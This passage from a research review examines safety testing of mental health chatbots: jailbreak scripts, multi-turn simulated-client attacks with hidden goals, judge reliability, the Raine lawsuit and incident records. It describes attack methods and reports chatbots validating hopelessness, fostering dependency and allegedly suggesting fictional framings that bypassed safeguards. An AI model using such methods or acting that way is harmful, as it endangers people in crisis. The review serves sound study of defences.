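| GPT-5 | 20.3% → 30.7% | 12.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.0% → 68.7% | 44.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7% → 39.3% | 29.0% → 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.7% → 33.5% | 8.2% → 10.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.2% → 50.9% | 12.5% → 29.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 25.1% → 75.7% | 12.7% → 58.1% |

Ash produced the fewest harmful replies overall, but the added reason raised its rate of harmful replies on suicide and self-harm from 4 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000, about the same as Gemini's. A model can therefore do almost perfectly on a published script and still produce far more harmful replies when one sentence is added. The definition of harm was broad and included replies that made the behaviour seem normal as well as those that gave instructions.

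Ash also answered fewer questions of any kind. In another test, Stamatis and colleagues asked 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by risk. The four lowest-risk questions covered topics such as national statistics. All three GPT-5 models answered these directly every time, while Ash did so 5% of the time. Ash's low rate of harmful replies may partly result from avoiding the subject. Slingshot's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from this test whether that reflects good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

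### What real conversations showed

The larger part of the study examined 20,000 conversations between Ash and its users, half from September 2025 and half from December. The users had agreed to share their data for research. In the app, a separate classifier looks for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and displays a banner with sources of help. A model judge read each conversation four times, and psychologists reviewed the ones the judge flagged but the classifier missed.

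The judge flagged 800 conversations. The classifier had caught 456 of them, and the psychologists found no suicide or self-harm risk in another 264. The remaining 80 conversations contained a real risk that the classifier had missed. Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of those. The other three concerned self-harm. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline. In the third, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, though the user had received some a week earlier and later wrote that the urge had passed.

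Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. The 800 include 264 in which psychologists found no risk. Among the 80 confirmed conversations that the classifier missed, the failure rate was 3.75%.

Both figures are reliable only if the judge flagged the right conversations, so clinicians also read a random sample of 600 without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found six with a real risk, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six. The study concludes that failures probably occur in no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But most conversations involve no risk, so that limit is little help in estimating how often Ash fails people who are suicidal. With only six cases, the true failure rate for people at risk could be as high as about 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) and the sample could still contain no failures.

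Real users also wrote in ways that no published test had anticipated. One invented a code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and degrees of danger, and explained it in plain words. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the meaning, but Ash recognised it and gave crisis resources. Someone who never explained their code might be much harder to help. A researcher writing test messages would have trouble inventing such a code.

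The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the company's findings. The audit also did not look for users who were trying to get around the safeguards, so it provides little evidence of how Ash would respond to one.

### From forbidden text to harmful relationships

Schoene and Canca looked for text that a chatbot should not produce. A chatbot can also harm someone without producing such text, by repeatedly agreeing that their life is hopeless or by encouraging them to rely only on the chatbot. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether they can push a chatbot into a harmful relationship with the user.

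In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) compared the two kinds of test on three openly available mental health chatbots. When users asked directly about suicide, the chatbots gave suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time. The researchers then had a language model play a distressed client who revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. A search program explored many versions of each conversation, focusing on those that were going badly. It found 67 distinct ways the conversations could fail. In 15 of these, the chatbot missed a growing crisis, and all three chatbots had failures of this kind.

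The most common failure, with 19 examples, was a spiral of validation. The client said things were hopeless, and the chatbot replied that it was understandable to feel that way. The client then revealed something darker and received another sympathetic reply. After 12 to 15 turns, the client expressed more hopelessness than at the start, though each reply looked kind on its own. A filter that checks one reply at a time would have been unlikely to block any of them.

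Chandra and colleagues also describe two earlier attempts to test for mental health harms. In EmoAgent, simulated vulnerable users filled in a standard depression questionnaire, and 34% of the simulations ended with worse symptoms. CounselBench uses adversarial questions written by experts. Chandra and colleagues think such tests can detect deterioration but do not explain how it happens.

### Clients with a hidden goal

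In *Do No Harm*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed the Persona-based Client Simulation Attack, which combines a jailbreak with a simulated client. The attacking program is a Llama model with its trained refusals removed. It receives a client profile and a style of speech drawn from counselling dialogues, along with a hidden goal, such as getting the chatbot to endorse a dangerous belief. During the conversation, it chooses among several ways to pressure the chatbot, including asking for reassurance and talking in metaphors. A second model scores the chatbot's replies and helps select the next message.

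The researchers tested eight models, two of them fine-tuned for counselling, and compared the method with four existing multi-turn attacks called Chain of Attack, AMA, Crescendo and Actor Attack. For one score, they classed each reply as a refusal, a cautious answer or an acceptance, and counted the last two as successes for the attacker. For the other, they counted a success if a judge found harmful content, compliance with the hidden goal, a claim to be a clinician, or "toxic empathy", meaning sympathy that endorses something harmful.

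| Score | Simulated client attack, range over eight models | Four other attacks, range over eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Any reply except a refusal | 67% to 88% | 29% to 69% |
| At least one of four harms | 71% to 89% | 11% to 66% |

The refusal score makes the chatbots look worse than they were. A person in distress may need a careful, supportive answer, and a flat refusal can be the wrong response. Xu and colleagues also report a safety score that gives a refusal 1 point, a cautious answer 0.5 and an acceptance 0. If A is the attack success rate and S the average safety score, the share of full acceptances is

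accepted = 2 − A − 2S

For GPT-5.1, A was 0.74 and S was 0.53, so the model fully accepted about 20% of the time. Most of the answers counted as successes for the attacker were cautious, and some may have been good safe completions. By the same calculation, GPT-5.1 fully accepted about 21% of the time under Chain of Attack, so the new method had no advantage on that measure. It had a large advantage against the smaller Llama model, which fully accepted about 30% of the time, compared with 9% or less under the other attacks.

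The judge detected toxic empathy in 44% of the chatbot's replies to the simulated client, and in no more than 25% with any other attack. Harmful content appeared in 27% of replies to the simulated client, about the same as with AMA (29%) and Crescendo (27%). More than a quarter of the successful attacks produced neither harmful information nor compliance with the hidden goal, and counted as successful only because of how the chatbot had behaved towards the client.

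The client's personality mattered more than the tactics. Removing the profile and style drawn from counselling cut the attack's success rate on the smaller Llama model from 89% to 36% by the judge's score, while keeping the profile but removing the adaptive tactics cut it to 55%. The two counselling models were about as vulnerable as the general ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that training in therapeutic empathy makes a model put rapport ahead of safety. This is plausible, but two small models are weak evidence for it.

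Ordinary filters did little against this attack. A filter that looks for unnatural text caught none of the messages. A system that uses another model to look for harmful intent reduced the attack's success rate by 5 to 18 percentage points, depending on the target.

### A search for each kind of harm

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) searched for a wider range of harms, in seven categories: toxic language, false statements, gaslighting, encouraging dependency, blaming, treating normal feelings as illness, and dismissing the client's concerns. In each category, a chatbot can start the harm or go along with something the client started, and its part can be direct or indirect. These four roles across seven categories give 28 harmful behaviours.

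For each behaviour, GPT-4o mini played a client who tried to provoke it. The clients were based on 58 psychological profiles, and conversations lasted up to ten turns. If an attempt failed, the program revised its approach and tried again, up to five times. It kept the worst conversation for each behaviour, which stopped the search from returning to the same easy weakness.

The researchers adapted three other attack methods to the same task. PAIR and TAP each search for a single message that works, and X-Teaming uses several models to plan an attack over many turns.

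| Method | Attack success rate, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| TAP | 1.4% to 31.5% |
| PAIR | 24.0% to 51.6% |
| MHSafeEval, first attempt only | 52.9% to 87.3% |
| X-Teaming | 69.3% to 93.7% |
| MHSafeEval, with revisions | 91.4% to 99.7% |

The difference between PAIR or TAP and the multi-turn methods suggests that these harms are much easier to cause over a whole conversation. When the researchers removed multi-turn interaction from their own method, its success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 98% to 16%.

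GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in 60.3% of cases on the first attempt and in 94.3% after revisions, but much of this increase may come from repetition rather than the revisions themselves. If attempts were independent, six of them, without learning from earlier ones, would have produced at least one failure in 99.6% of cases. The real figure for repetition alone would be lower, but the study does not report it.

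The success rates are also very high because it took little for an attack to count as successful. A judge rated replies from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm), and a rating of 2 ("minimal concern") counted as a success. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or redirected the client in 85.9% of cases, yet attacks on it had a 97.0% success rate. If both figures cover the same conversations, then in at least 82.9% of them the model refused or redirected the client and the attack still counted as successful.

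In one of the study's examples of a mild failure, a client says that co-workers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The chatbot says that exclusion is painful and gently suggests considering other explanations. The researchers class this as level 2 gaslighting, but asking a client to consider other explanations is also a standard technique in cognitive behavioural therapy. Whether it does harm depends on whether the co-workers really are excluding the client, which the chatbot cannot know.

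### The Oxford audit

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined how the risk depends on the user. Researchers at Oxford, University College London and elsewhere simulated users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment. Each user wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as agreement with a belief, permission for something risky, or closeness. The researchers tested each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine models, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

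Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions not to ask for step-by-step directions for self-harm, violence or crime, but to choose messages likely to make the chatbot fail. The test was adversarial, although the simulated users sounded like vulnerable people rather than jailbreakers.

A judge scored how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Scores were highest for users with psychosis and mania and lowest for those with OCD, and they rose as conversations went on. Simulated users without a mental health condition, who wanted the same six things, received significantly safer replies. This control suggests that the kind of request does not fully explain the results.

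The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average score of 1.02, almost the lowest possible. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. A copy of Sonnet had played the users and another Anthropic model had been the judge, so the researchers repeated Sonnet's test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9, still lower than any other model's in the main test.

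Among the other eight models, 518 of 720 conversations contained a reply that scored at least 7 early enough for the researchers to test the effect of changing it. They replaced that reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were slightly less concerning for at least five turns, by an average of 0.41 points on the ten-point scale. Rewriting the user's message just before the high-scoring reply also made the reply safer, but operators can't rewrite what their users say.

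The study has ties to industry too. One of its two lead researchers works for Microsoft and owns its stock, the other is a paid consultant to Microsoft AI, and Microsoft AI paid for the doctors who checked the ratings. The study did not test Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. Such ties are common in this field because people with the data and the clinical staff often work for companies. For example, almost all the researchers who wrote *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of how chatbots handle suicide risk, work for Spring Health, a mental health company.

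### Is a simulated client an attacker or a patient?

| Test | Who plays the user | The user's aim | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoene and Canca | Researchers with a script | Obtain dangerous information | No fixed threshold |
| Xu and colleagues | A Llama model without refusals | Reach a hidden goal while staying in character | Any reply except a refusal, or any of four harms |
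| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Draw out one of 28 harmful behaviours | A rating of 2 or more out of 5 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Make the chatbot fail while staying in character | No single threshold; scores from 1 to 10 |
| Stamatis and colleagues, audit | Real users | Their own reasons | A real risk with no crisis resources offered |

A simulated client in these tests talks like a patient but has an attacker's purpose. This makes the results hard to apply to ordinary use. Let q(c) be the probability that a real client has a particular conversation c, and let h(c) be how harmful the chatbot's part in it is. The average harm to real clients is

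Σ q(c) · h(c)

An adversarial test searches for very harmful conversations, regardless of how likely they are. It can show that a dangerous conversation is possible and plausible, but not whether one client in ten or one in a million would have it. The University of Oxford likewise warns that its audit results do not estimate how often such conversations occur in ordinary use.

The tests are still relevant to patients because a real person may do unintentionally what the simulated client does on purpose. Someone with psychosis may look for agreement with a delusion, and someone who fears abandonment may keep asking for reassurance. A real client can also persist for longer than a test that stops after ten turns. The simulations can't settle whether a person who deliberately gets around a safeguard should count as an attacker.

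Clinicians have generally found the simulated clients believable. In the Oxford audit, doctors described 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. However, they saw one exchange at a time, so they could not judge whether a whole conversation developed realistically. Xu and colleagues asked people with clinical psychology backgrounds to compare their simulated client with other attacks, and they judged the client more realistic in 96.4% of comparisons. The comparison favoured the simulated client, because some of the other attacks were obviously technical instructions. Neither study asked clinicians to tell simulated clients from real ones.

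Simulated clients can write believable sentences and still react unrealistically. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, the client's distress rose after dismissive replies and fell after empathic ones because the researchers had written those rules. Similarly, when a language model fills in a depression questionnaire, its answers are predictions of what a depressed person would say, which may not match how a real person would feel after the same conversation. Simulated clients are also much less varied than real ones. Those in *Do No Harm* came from English-language counselling material, and the Oxford researchers warn that their 30 profiles do not capture differences of age, culture and language.

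### How far model judges agree with clinicians

Nearly all the results from simulated clients depend on a language model's opinion of what is harmful. Lee and colleagues had two experts check 100 exchanges and compared their verdicts with the judge's. One expert agreed with the judge 86.8% of the time, which sounds high. But most of the exchanges were harmful in both their opinions, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

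κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.33 implies that the expected chance agreement was about 80%. Kappa was 0.39 for the other expert. Both values conventionally count as only fair agreement.

The exact success rates in MHSafeEval depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rated the same replies as the original judge, GPT-4o mini, the two agreed on whether a reply was harmful 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the model being tested. For five of the eight models, the researchers could not distinguish the agreement rate from 50%, the rate expected from a coin toss.

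Xu and colleagues report that their judge's ratings matched the majority rating of three annotators on 87.5% of 48 exchanges. They do not correct this figure for chance agreement, and the judge rated about 82% of all replies to the attack unsafe. If the annotators found unsafe replies equally common, rating every reply unsafe would have matched their majority about 82% of the time.

In the Oxford audit, the judge's ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of 27 doctors, while the ratings of two doctors judging the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports using it, but also shows how little the doctors agreed on what they were measuring. Most did not give a specialty, and none of those who did was a psychiatrist. One of the lead researchers, a psychiatrist, agreed with the judge more closely when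 rating whole conversations, but he had helped to design the test.

Scores from two judge models made by different companies had a correlation of 0.91 on the same audit. Both models may be accurate, or they may have learned similar criteria for harmful replies and make the same mistakes. Adding more model judges would not settle this without more ratings from clinicians.

Judges seem to do better with narrower questions. In the random sample of 600 conversations with Ash, the judge checked whether users showed signs of suicide risk or self-harm. It found all six cases clinicians had confirmed and raised five false alarms. Recognising a risk in what someone writes is probably easier than deciding whether a sympathetic reply went slightly too far. But six cases are too few to show that the judge is reliable, and TherapyProbe's automatic detector missed about a quarter of the crisis failures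 people had labelled.

### One model, several verdicts

Three of these tests included GPT-5.1. It gave unsafe replies to 0.3% of the messages in Schoene and Canca's scripts and harmful replies to 52% of the plain requests from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. With Xu and colleagues' simulated client, its failure rate was 71% or 74%, depending on the score. Results for Anthropic's models varied similarly. Sonnet 4.5 had an almost perfect score in the Oxford audit, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 failed 97% of the time in MHSafeEval. The two models differ, but MHSafeEval's low threshold probably explains more of the gap.

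Overall, recent models usually resist a known script that asks for explicit information about suicide or self-harm. They are less reliable when a request comes with an innocent reason, and they often respond badly, by the judges' standards, to a client who seeks agreement or closeness over many turns. Several teams found this last problem using different methods, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how large it is.

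None of the tests includes GPT-6 Astra or its successors, and Lee and colleagues avoided the largest commercial models because of the cost. In the Oxford audit, newer models were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok, so the current leading models may well do better than these results suggest. Results for older models still matter, because a small support app may run on Llama 3.1, Qwen or another open-weight model long after newer ones appear.

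## Is a distressed user who gets past a safeguard an attacker?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot they want to hurt themselves, gets a refusal, and then gets an answer by saying the question is for research. That user has carried out a jailbreak, and the scripts that Schoene and Canca tested followed this pattern. But the user is also the person in most danger, and security engineers and clinicians would respond to them in opposite ways.

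Security engineers usually define an adversary by what a person can do to a system, not by why they do it, and with good reason: wording that gets past a safeguard works for everyone who types it. They usually respond by blocking the request, flagging the account and banning people who persist. A clinician who learned that a patient was trying to get around a protective measure would take it as a sign of greater danger and pay closer attention. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who co-wrote a study of chatbots' answers about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that with such patients, doctors can even "put a hold on their civil liberties", and noted that chatbots have no such responsibility.

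Using separate terms for the act and the person removes some of the conflict. A desperate person can write a jailbreak as easily as a criminal can, but "threat actor" is a poor term for someone who means no harm to other users or the operator. Schoene and Canca call for "child-proof" protections. Manufacturers test child-proof medicine caps against determined children, but nobody calls a child who opens one an attacker. A developer can likewise assume during testing that users will try everything, and still treat a user who succeeds as someone to protect.

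### Raine v. OpenAI

The dispute has reached the courts. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August.

In the *Complaint* (2025) by Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, the family's lawyers, the parents allege that their son told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts many times over several months. They say the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but also gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. They also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested his questions might be for a piece of writing, and offered to help if so. When it later resisted answering a question, they say, he told it he was working on a character, and it answered. The lawyers argue that the chatbot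 had taught him to get past its safeguards.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Its court filing lists "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among possible causes (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*). OpenAI also argued that he had worked around the filters and disguised his intentions, The Decoder reported.

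The company also relied on its terms of use. PC Gamer noted that these prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. NBC News's report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* said they also forbid users to bypass safeguards and require those under 18 to have a parent's consent. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and said the teenager had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

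The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. The user could also have given a false reason for some questions after stating his real one elsewhere. If the family's account is right, he had already told the chatbot what his later false reasons concealed.

OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weaker. On the day the family sued, the company said in a public statement that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent and receives a hotline number but, many messages later, gets an answer that breaks the company's rules. The user in that example need not be attempting a jailbreak.

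The full record is not yet public. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint quoted the chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, OpenAI adds that the family chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that the court would decide what to make public.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with 11 others against OpenAI. The Raines opposed this and OpenAI supported it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. By October, lawyers had filed four more private suits and expected them to join the group, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Eight state attorneys general sued separately that week.

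In some of the October complaints, the plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's guardrails are too easy to circumvent, and they present circumvention as evidence of a defective product. OpenAI presents it as the user's misconduct, and can base that argument on the same transcript.

In other coordinated cases, users may not have circumvented any safeguard. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs. Someone who believes a delusion has no reason to disguise it, and a chatbot may do harm just by agreeing with it.

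### Should a disclosure keep protection switched on?

Schoene and Canca propose that once a user discloses an imminent intention to harm themselves or others, a chatbot's safeguards should stay on and be hard to turn off. They would apply this to partner violence, mass shootings and explosives as well as suicide. A user could not turn the safeguards off just by claiming an academic purpose, because a new reason for asking does not retract the intention already disclosed. They also point out that distraction and delay can help a person through an impulsive crisis. A safeguard that a determined user could eventually get past might therefore still save a life.

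Probability supports part of this argument. When a user writes something new, the odds that they are at risk change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(words | at risk) / P(words | not at risk)

In an invented example, one in 100 people who ask about suicide for a novel is personally at risk, and people at risk are 50 times as likely as the others to make a plain statement of suicidal intent. Such a statement raises the probability of risk from 1% to about 34%. The user then explains that the question is for a novel. If 90% of people who are not at risk would say this to clear up the misunderstanding, and 30% of those at risk would say it to get an answer, the probability falls to about 14%, which is still well above 1%.

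The explanation also becomes weaker evidence as people learn that it works. If 90% of those at risk gave it too, the probability would stay at 34%. The evidence is weaker still if the chatbot suggested the explanation, as the Raines allege.

Most novelists would never trigger the protection, because they don't say they intend to harm themselves, but a writer who pastes in a character's first-person monologue might. That writer could still get help with the character's grief, the dialogue and the family's reaction if the protection withholds only practical directions for self-harm, but not if it ends every conversation that mentions suicide.

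Researchers and clinicians have a stronger claim to detailed information, and they may quote a patient's words. Schoene and Canca suggest verified user roles that give some professionals more access. That could work inside a hospital's own system, but on a public app it would exclude students and helpline volunteers. Checking a licence would also confirm only that a user is, for example, a doctor, and that doctor could still be suicidal.

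Worried relatives are harder to accommodate. A mother who writes that her son wants to die needs to know the warning signs, what to lock away and whom to call. Some of that information overlaps with what the safeguard is meant to withhold. A chatbot that treats her as the person at risk could refuse her when she urgently needs help, but if it always accepts her explanation, people who are in danger themselves could use the same explanation to get past the safeguard.

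Jokes cause trouble because real danger is rare. OpenAI's estimate was that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. Imagine a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The share of flagged users who really show those signs would be

(0.0015 × 0.99) / (0.0015 × 0.99 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 13%

About seven in eight flagged users would be joking, quoting a song or talking about someone else. That error rate may be acceptable if a flag means a kinder answer and no practical directions for the rest of the conversation. It would be much harder to defend if a flag restricted the user's account for months.

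People also recover, and someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts last year may now be training as a counsellor. Schoene and Canca ask what, if anything, should switch the protection off, but don't answer the question. A user can type a retraction as easily as a false reason, so a single message probably shouldn't be enough. It seems better for the protection to lapse after a period without new signs of danger.

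A protection that lasts beyond one conversation requires the operator to store a record that the user was suicidal. A partner with the user's phone could find that record, an attacker who can read stored memories could steal it, and a court might see it. The record is also tied to an account, which a sibling may share. An operator could reduce these risks by storing a marker with an expiry date instead of the user's words. Keeping protection on within a single conversation needs no new record, but it would do little for someone who confides in a chatbot over several months, as Adam Raine allegedly did.

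Users can still avoid the protection by never mentioning their intention, and the proposal could even teach them to hide it if disclosing it brings restrictions. This is another reason to make the protection narrow, so that someone who discloses gets more support than before and loses access only to practical directions. With that limit, there is a strong case for keeping the protection on throughout a conversation. The case for keeping it on across conversations depends on how well the operator guards the record and whether the restriction ends.

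### The developers' side

A developer has to infer danger from text, and the Raine case shows how uncertain that inference can be. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the teenager's messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. A rule that acted only above 90% would have missed 94% of the flagged messages. The system allegedly gave a score of zero to a photograph he sent on his last day, although the family says his earlier messages made its meaning plain.

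The pattern over time was clearer than most single messages. The family alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, which supports their argument that OpenAI should have assessed whole conversations. But the lawyers chose these figures knowing the outcome. A threshold low enough to flag this pattern would also flag people who talk about dark thoughts every week but are in no immediate danger, and the complaint includes no estimate of how many.

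The family wants OpenAI to bring back outright refusal, which they say the company required of ChatGPT from 2022. The guideline they quote required ChatGPT to refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The lawyers read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, which is broader than the wording. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced the guideline with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, the model was supposed to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources where applicable and not "change or quit the conversation".

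The family alleges that OpenAI made this change to keep people talking and calls the new instructions contradictory. Commercial motives may have played a part, but the instructions are compatible in principle. A helpline volunteer stays on the line and still won't explain suicide methods. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may feel rejected by a flat refusal or a bare hotline number. Mehrotra summarised the usual chatbot response as "You should call the suicide hotline. Seeya." It is hard to train a model to stay both warm and firm over hundreds of messages, because warmth so easily turns into agreement.

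In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from the Model Spec's section on disallowed content to one on risky situations. The document still said the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", so the ban remained, though less prominently. The section it was moved from had a rule that disguised material, such as text in code or another language, counted as the material itself. The family also alleges that an instruction to "assume best intentions" led the model to disregard months of evidence, but the complaint does not show how much that instruction affected any particular reply.

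OpenAI has since made its policy on fiction depend on age. Altman wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (September 2025) that ChatGPT should not give adults suicide instructions by default but should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. He wrote that it should not discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec and told the model to keep its limits for them when a request is framed as fictional, hypothetical, historical or educational.

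For teenagers, the age rule comes close to what Schoene and Canca want, and it applies even if the user never discloses anything. It also turns away a 17-year-old who is writing honestly about a friend's death. The rule offers no comparable guarantee for an adult who has disclosed an intention and then mentions a novel.

Other changes involve people outside the conversation. OpenAI introduced parental controls, including alerts to parents, in September 2025. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults choose someone for the company to notify if the user seems to need support. It also described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. The family had criticised the lack of such tests, citing OpenAI figures showing that GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in multi-turn conversations.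 The two tests used different prompts, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

### Who gets counted as an attacker

Laboratory attack success rates measure how well a safeguard holds, whatever the user's motive, and the tests involve no real people in crisis. Neither these rates nor a company's log of jailbreak attempts is a good basis for estimating how many attackers there are.

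A log that counts every reworded request after a refusal as an attack will include people in crisis. Roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users may show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. If 1% of them were refused and tried again with a different reason, the log would gain 15,000 "attacks" a week, none from a threat actor. The 1% is hypothetical, but even a small share of such a large group could outnumber the outsiders who target vulnerable users. A company that relied on that total might spend its money on catching and banning attackers, and ban some of the people who most needed help.

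Classing reworded requests as attacks can make a product look safer than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers to suicidal users, 60 of them after the user reworded a request. If the company counts those 60 as attacks, it reports only 40 ordinary failures, though all 100 answers were dangerous. It also shifts the blame for the 60 from itself to the users.

Public reports have the opposite bias, because they start with people who came to harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with usable data on evidence, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and one on police or medical documents. These figures count articles, so a death that many outlets covered is counted many times. An excerpt chosen by a family or company may also leave out a message in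 which the user stated or disguised their intention.

Counts would be more useful if companies and researchers recorded separately whether the user evaded a safeguard, whether the user had shown signs of being at risk, and whether anyone else had interfered with the conversation. A single count of "attacks" would combine the Raine case with one in which a planted web page gave a suicidal user dangerous advice. In the Raine case, according to the family, the user had shown signs of being at risk and evaded a safeguard without anyone else interfering. In the web page case, the user would also have shown signs of being at risk, but someone else would have interfered and the user would not have evaded a safeguard.

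## Have attacks harmed users of mental health chatbots?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a case in which an outsider harmed someone by manipulating a chatbot that person was using for support. Chatbots have reportedly harmed vulnerable people, and some families have sued, but no outsider is known to have interfered in those cases.

A confirmed case would need evidence that an outsider interfered with the chatbot, that the interference changed a reply, that the person who received the reply wanted support, and that the reply contributed to harm. Several cases come close, but each lacks evidence for at least one of these points.

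### What the incident records contain

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Vulnerable chatbot users*, a page in a public collection of reports about harm from AI, listed four incidents. Two are the deaths of Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old woman who, like Raine, had confided in ChatGPT. A third covers OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. None of these three entries mentions an outsider.

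The fourth entry concerns hostile characters, and its title refers to at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm and sexualised minors. The number comes from Graphika, a company that analyses online communities. CyberScoop reported that Graphika had counted at least 10,000 characters advertised as sexualised minors, so the figure does not measure how many encouraged self-harm. Graphika's *Character Flaws* describes people in self-harm and eating disorder communities using chatbots as "self-harm buddies" and "anorexia coaches". Those users probably knew what kind of character they were opening, unlike someone using an ordinary support app whose input contains a hidden instruction.

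The database also includes a news report about an outsider altering medical conversations, Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), but it describes the experiment by Lee and colleagues, which used simulated patients. The report also wrongly states that over 80% of manipulated answers persisted for all three models, when the researchers' figure for Claude 3 Haiku was 39%. Because the database includes entries like this one, counting them can overstate the number of real attacks unless each is checked for whether it involved a real user.

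The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that collects news automatically. Its *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* (2026) lists worsening mental health, encouragement of self-harm and lawsuits over deaths. It attributes these to chatbots used for therapy and mentions no attacker.

The news articles reviewed in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* follow the same pattern. Among the 61 articles with a coded cause, the main cause given was the chatbot's behaviour in 45, the company or its design choices in eight, and a failure by regulators or platforms in two. It was mixed or unclear in the other six. No category was for interference by an outsider, and most of the lawsuits that prompted the coverage concern users' own conversations.

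### Tessa and the alleged "bad actors"

Tessa is the closest case involving a purpose-built chatbot, because its operator at first suggested that attackers were trying to make it misbehave. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, had offered Tessa on its website since February 2022. The company Cass ran the chatbot.

In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its answer mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for more detail, it gave her weight-loss advice, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Maxwell published her concerns, and NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

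NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had noticed unusual activity. VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* quotes her as saying traffic had surged by 600% the week before, with signs of "bad actors trying to trick Tessa". She said off-message replies made up 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25.

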